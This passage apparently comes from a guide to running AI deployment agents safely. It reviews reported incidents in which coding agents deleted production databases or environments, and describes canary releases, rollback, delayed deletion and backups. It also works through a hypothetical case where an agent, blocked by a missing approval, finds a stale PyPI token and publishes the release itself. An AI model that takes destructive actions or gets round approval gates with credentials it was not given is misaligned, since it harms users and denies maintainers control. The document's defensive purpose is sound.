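The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, puts much of the blame on PocketOS for using Cursor without strict supervision when its dangers were well known. Crane had anticipated this criticism, saying that his company used a leading model with explicit safety rules, as vendors recommend. Both points can be true. PocketOS was wrong to leave a powerful token where the agent could find it, and Railway's design let the agent use that token to delete data immediately.

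Alexey Grigorev describes another case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to clean up duplicate resources that he managed with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure from a written description. Before acting, the agent proposed Terraform's `destroy` command as a cleaner method. That seemed logical to him, so he let it continue, and it deleted the live database, network and servers of his course platform.

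Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude had earlier advised Grigorev against putting two websites on the same infrastructure. Grigorev gave permission, so the incident is a better example of an approval that failed because he misunderstood its scope than of an uninstructed action. An approval screen that listed the production database by name might have prevented it.

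According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. It attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says that any tool or a manual action could have caused it. The outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region.

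Gizmodo responds that although a person could have made the same mistake, an agent made this one. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but if the report is right, the agent decided to carry it out. Amazon's account is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a team can be certain of fixing a role but not a model's judgement. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access, which helps with both people and agents. Amazon also called the agent's involvement a coincidence, according to The Decoder, but that overlooks the extra risk of giving an agent permissions it doesn't need.

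### Gradual release, rollback and delayed deletion

An agent that deploys a web service can do less damage if a new version reaches only a few users at first. Suppose a shop that uses the payments library handles 20,000 checkouts an hour, and its deployment agent sends 5% of them to a new version. Normally 0.5% of checkouts fail, but a fault in the new version raises this to 2%. About 20 of the 1,000 checkouts sent to the new version in an hour would fail, instead of five.

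A fixed program could restore the old version after 13 failures. If failures are independent, this rule would catch the fault within the hour about 96% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 0.2% of normal hours. The fault would cause at most about 15 extra failed checkouts in that hour, compared with 300 if every customer had received the new version. The agent shouldn't be able to change the threshold or the failure count.

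Rollback restores the old code but not necessarily the data. If the new version deletes a database column containing refund records, rolling back the code won't recover them. A team can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first stops using the column, and the second deletes it after a waiting period and a tested backup.

Railway's 48-hour delay follows the same principle, but it helps only if someone notices within two days, and it doesn't restore rows that an agent deletes inside a database. To recover those rows, a team needs backups that the agent can't reach, and even these may be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and that backups recovered only part of the data.

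Neither a delay nor a backup helps once shops have installed a bad package, so a maintainer still has to approve every release of the payments library.

### An unexpected release, minute by minute

Suppose the payments library's deployment agent runs on the project's own machine, where a maintainer once left a PyPI token. The project has since switched to trusted publishing but never revoked the token. The network rules allow every PyPI address, including the one for uploads. Version 4.2.1 is waiting for approval, and the agent's working folder contains an unreviewed change that rounds some yen amounts down.

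| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The publishing job rejects version 4.2.1 because no maintainer has approved it. |
| 14:02 | The agent searches the machine, finds the old token and uploads the package itself. The gateway allows the connection and logs it. |
| 14:05 | A separate monitoring job compares PyPI with the approval records and finds no match. It cancels the run, disables all three agents' workflows and alerts the maintainers. |
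| 14:15 | The maintainer on call revokes the token and the agent's other credentials. She saves a copy of the package and deletes it from PyPI. |
| 14:30 | A second maintainer copies the logs and the machine's disk before anyone cleans it. |
| 15:00 | The maintainers publish a warning with the version number, the times and instructions for returning to 4.2.0. |
| 16:30 | After review, a maintainer approves version 4.2.2, and the fixed publishing job uploads it from a clean runner. |

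The monitoring job finds the release within three minutes because it has its own access to PyPI and doesn't depend on the agent's report. The maintainer deletes the release instead of "yanking" it, PyPI's milder option, because a shop whose lock file names version 4.2.1 could still install a yanked release. The replacement needs a new version number because PyPI doesn't accept the same file name twice.

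The next day, the maintainers read everything the agent had received. They find no instruction to publish in any comment, issue or file, so they treat the event as a control incident. They inform the model's provider and search for other changes the agent made that day. The main branch needs no repair because its protection rules still worked, but shops that installed 4.2.1 have to find and correct the wrong charges themselves.

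Before restarting the agent, the maintainers remove old credentials from the machine and block PyPI's upload address. They replay the recorded upload with a dummy token and confirm that the gateway now refuses it. They also add the scenario to the agent's test suite and run it 20 times. For the first few weeks, the agent may only recommend releases, and the maintainers rehearse the stop again with someone who wasn't on call that day.
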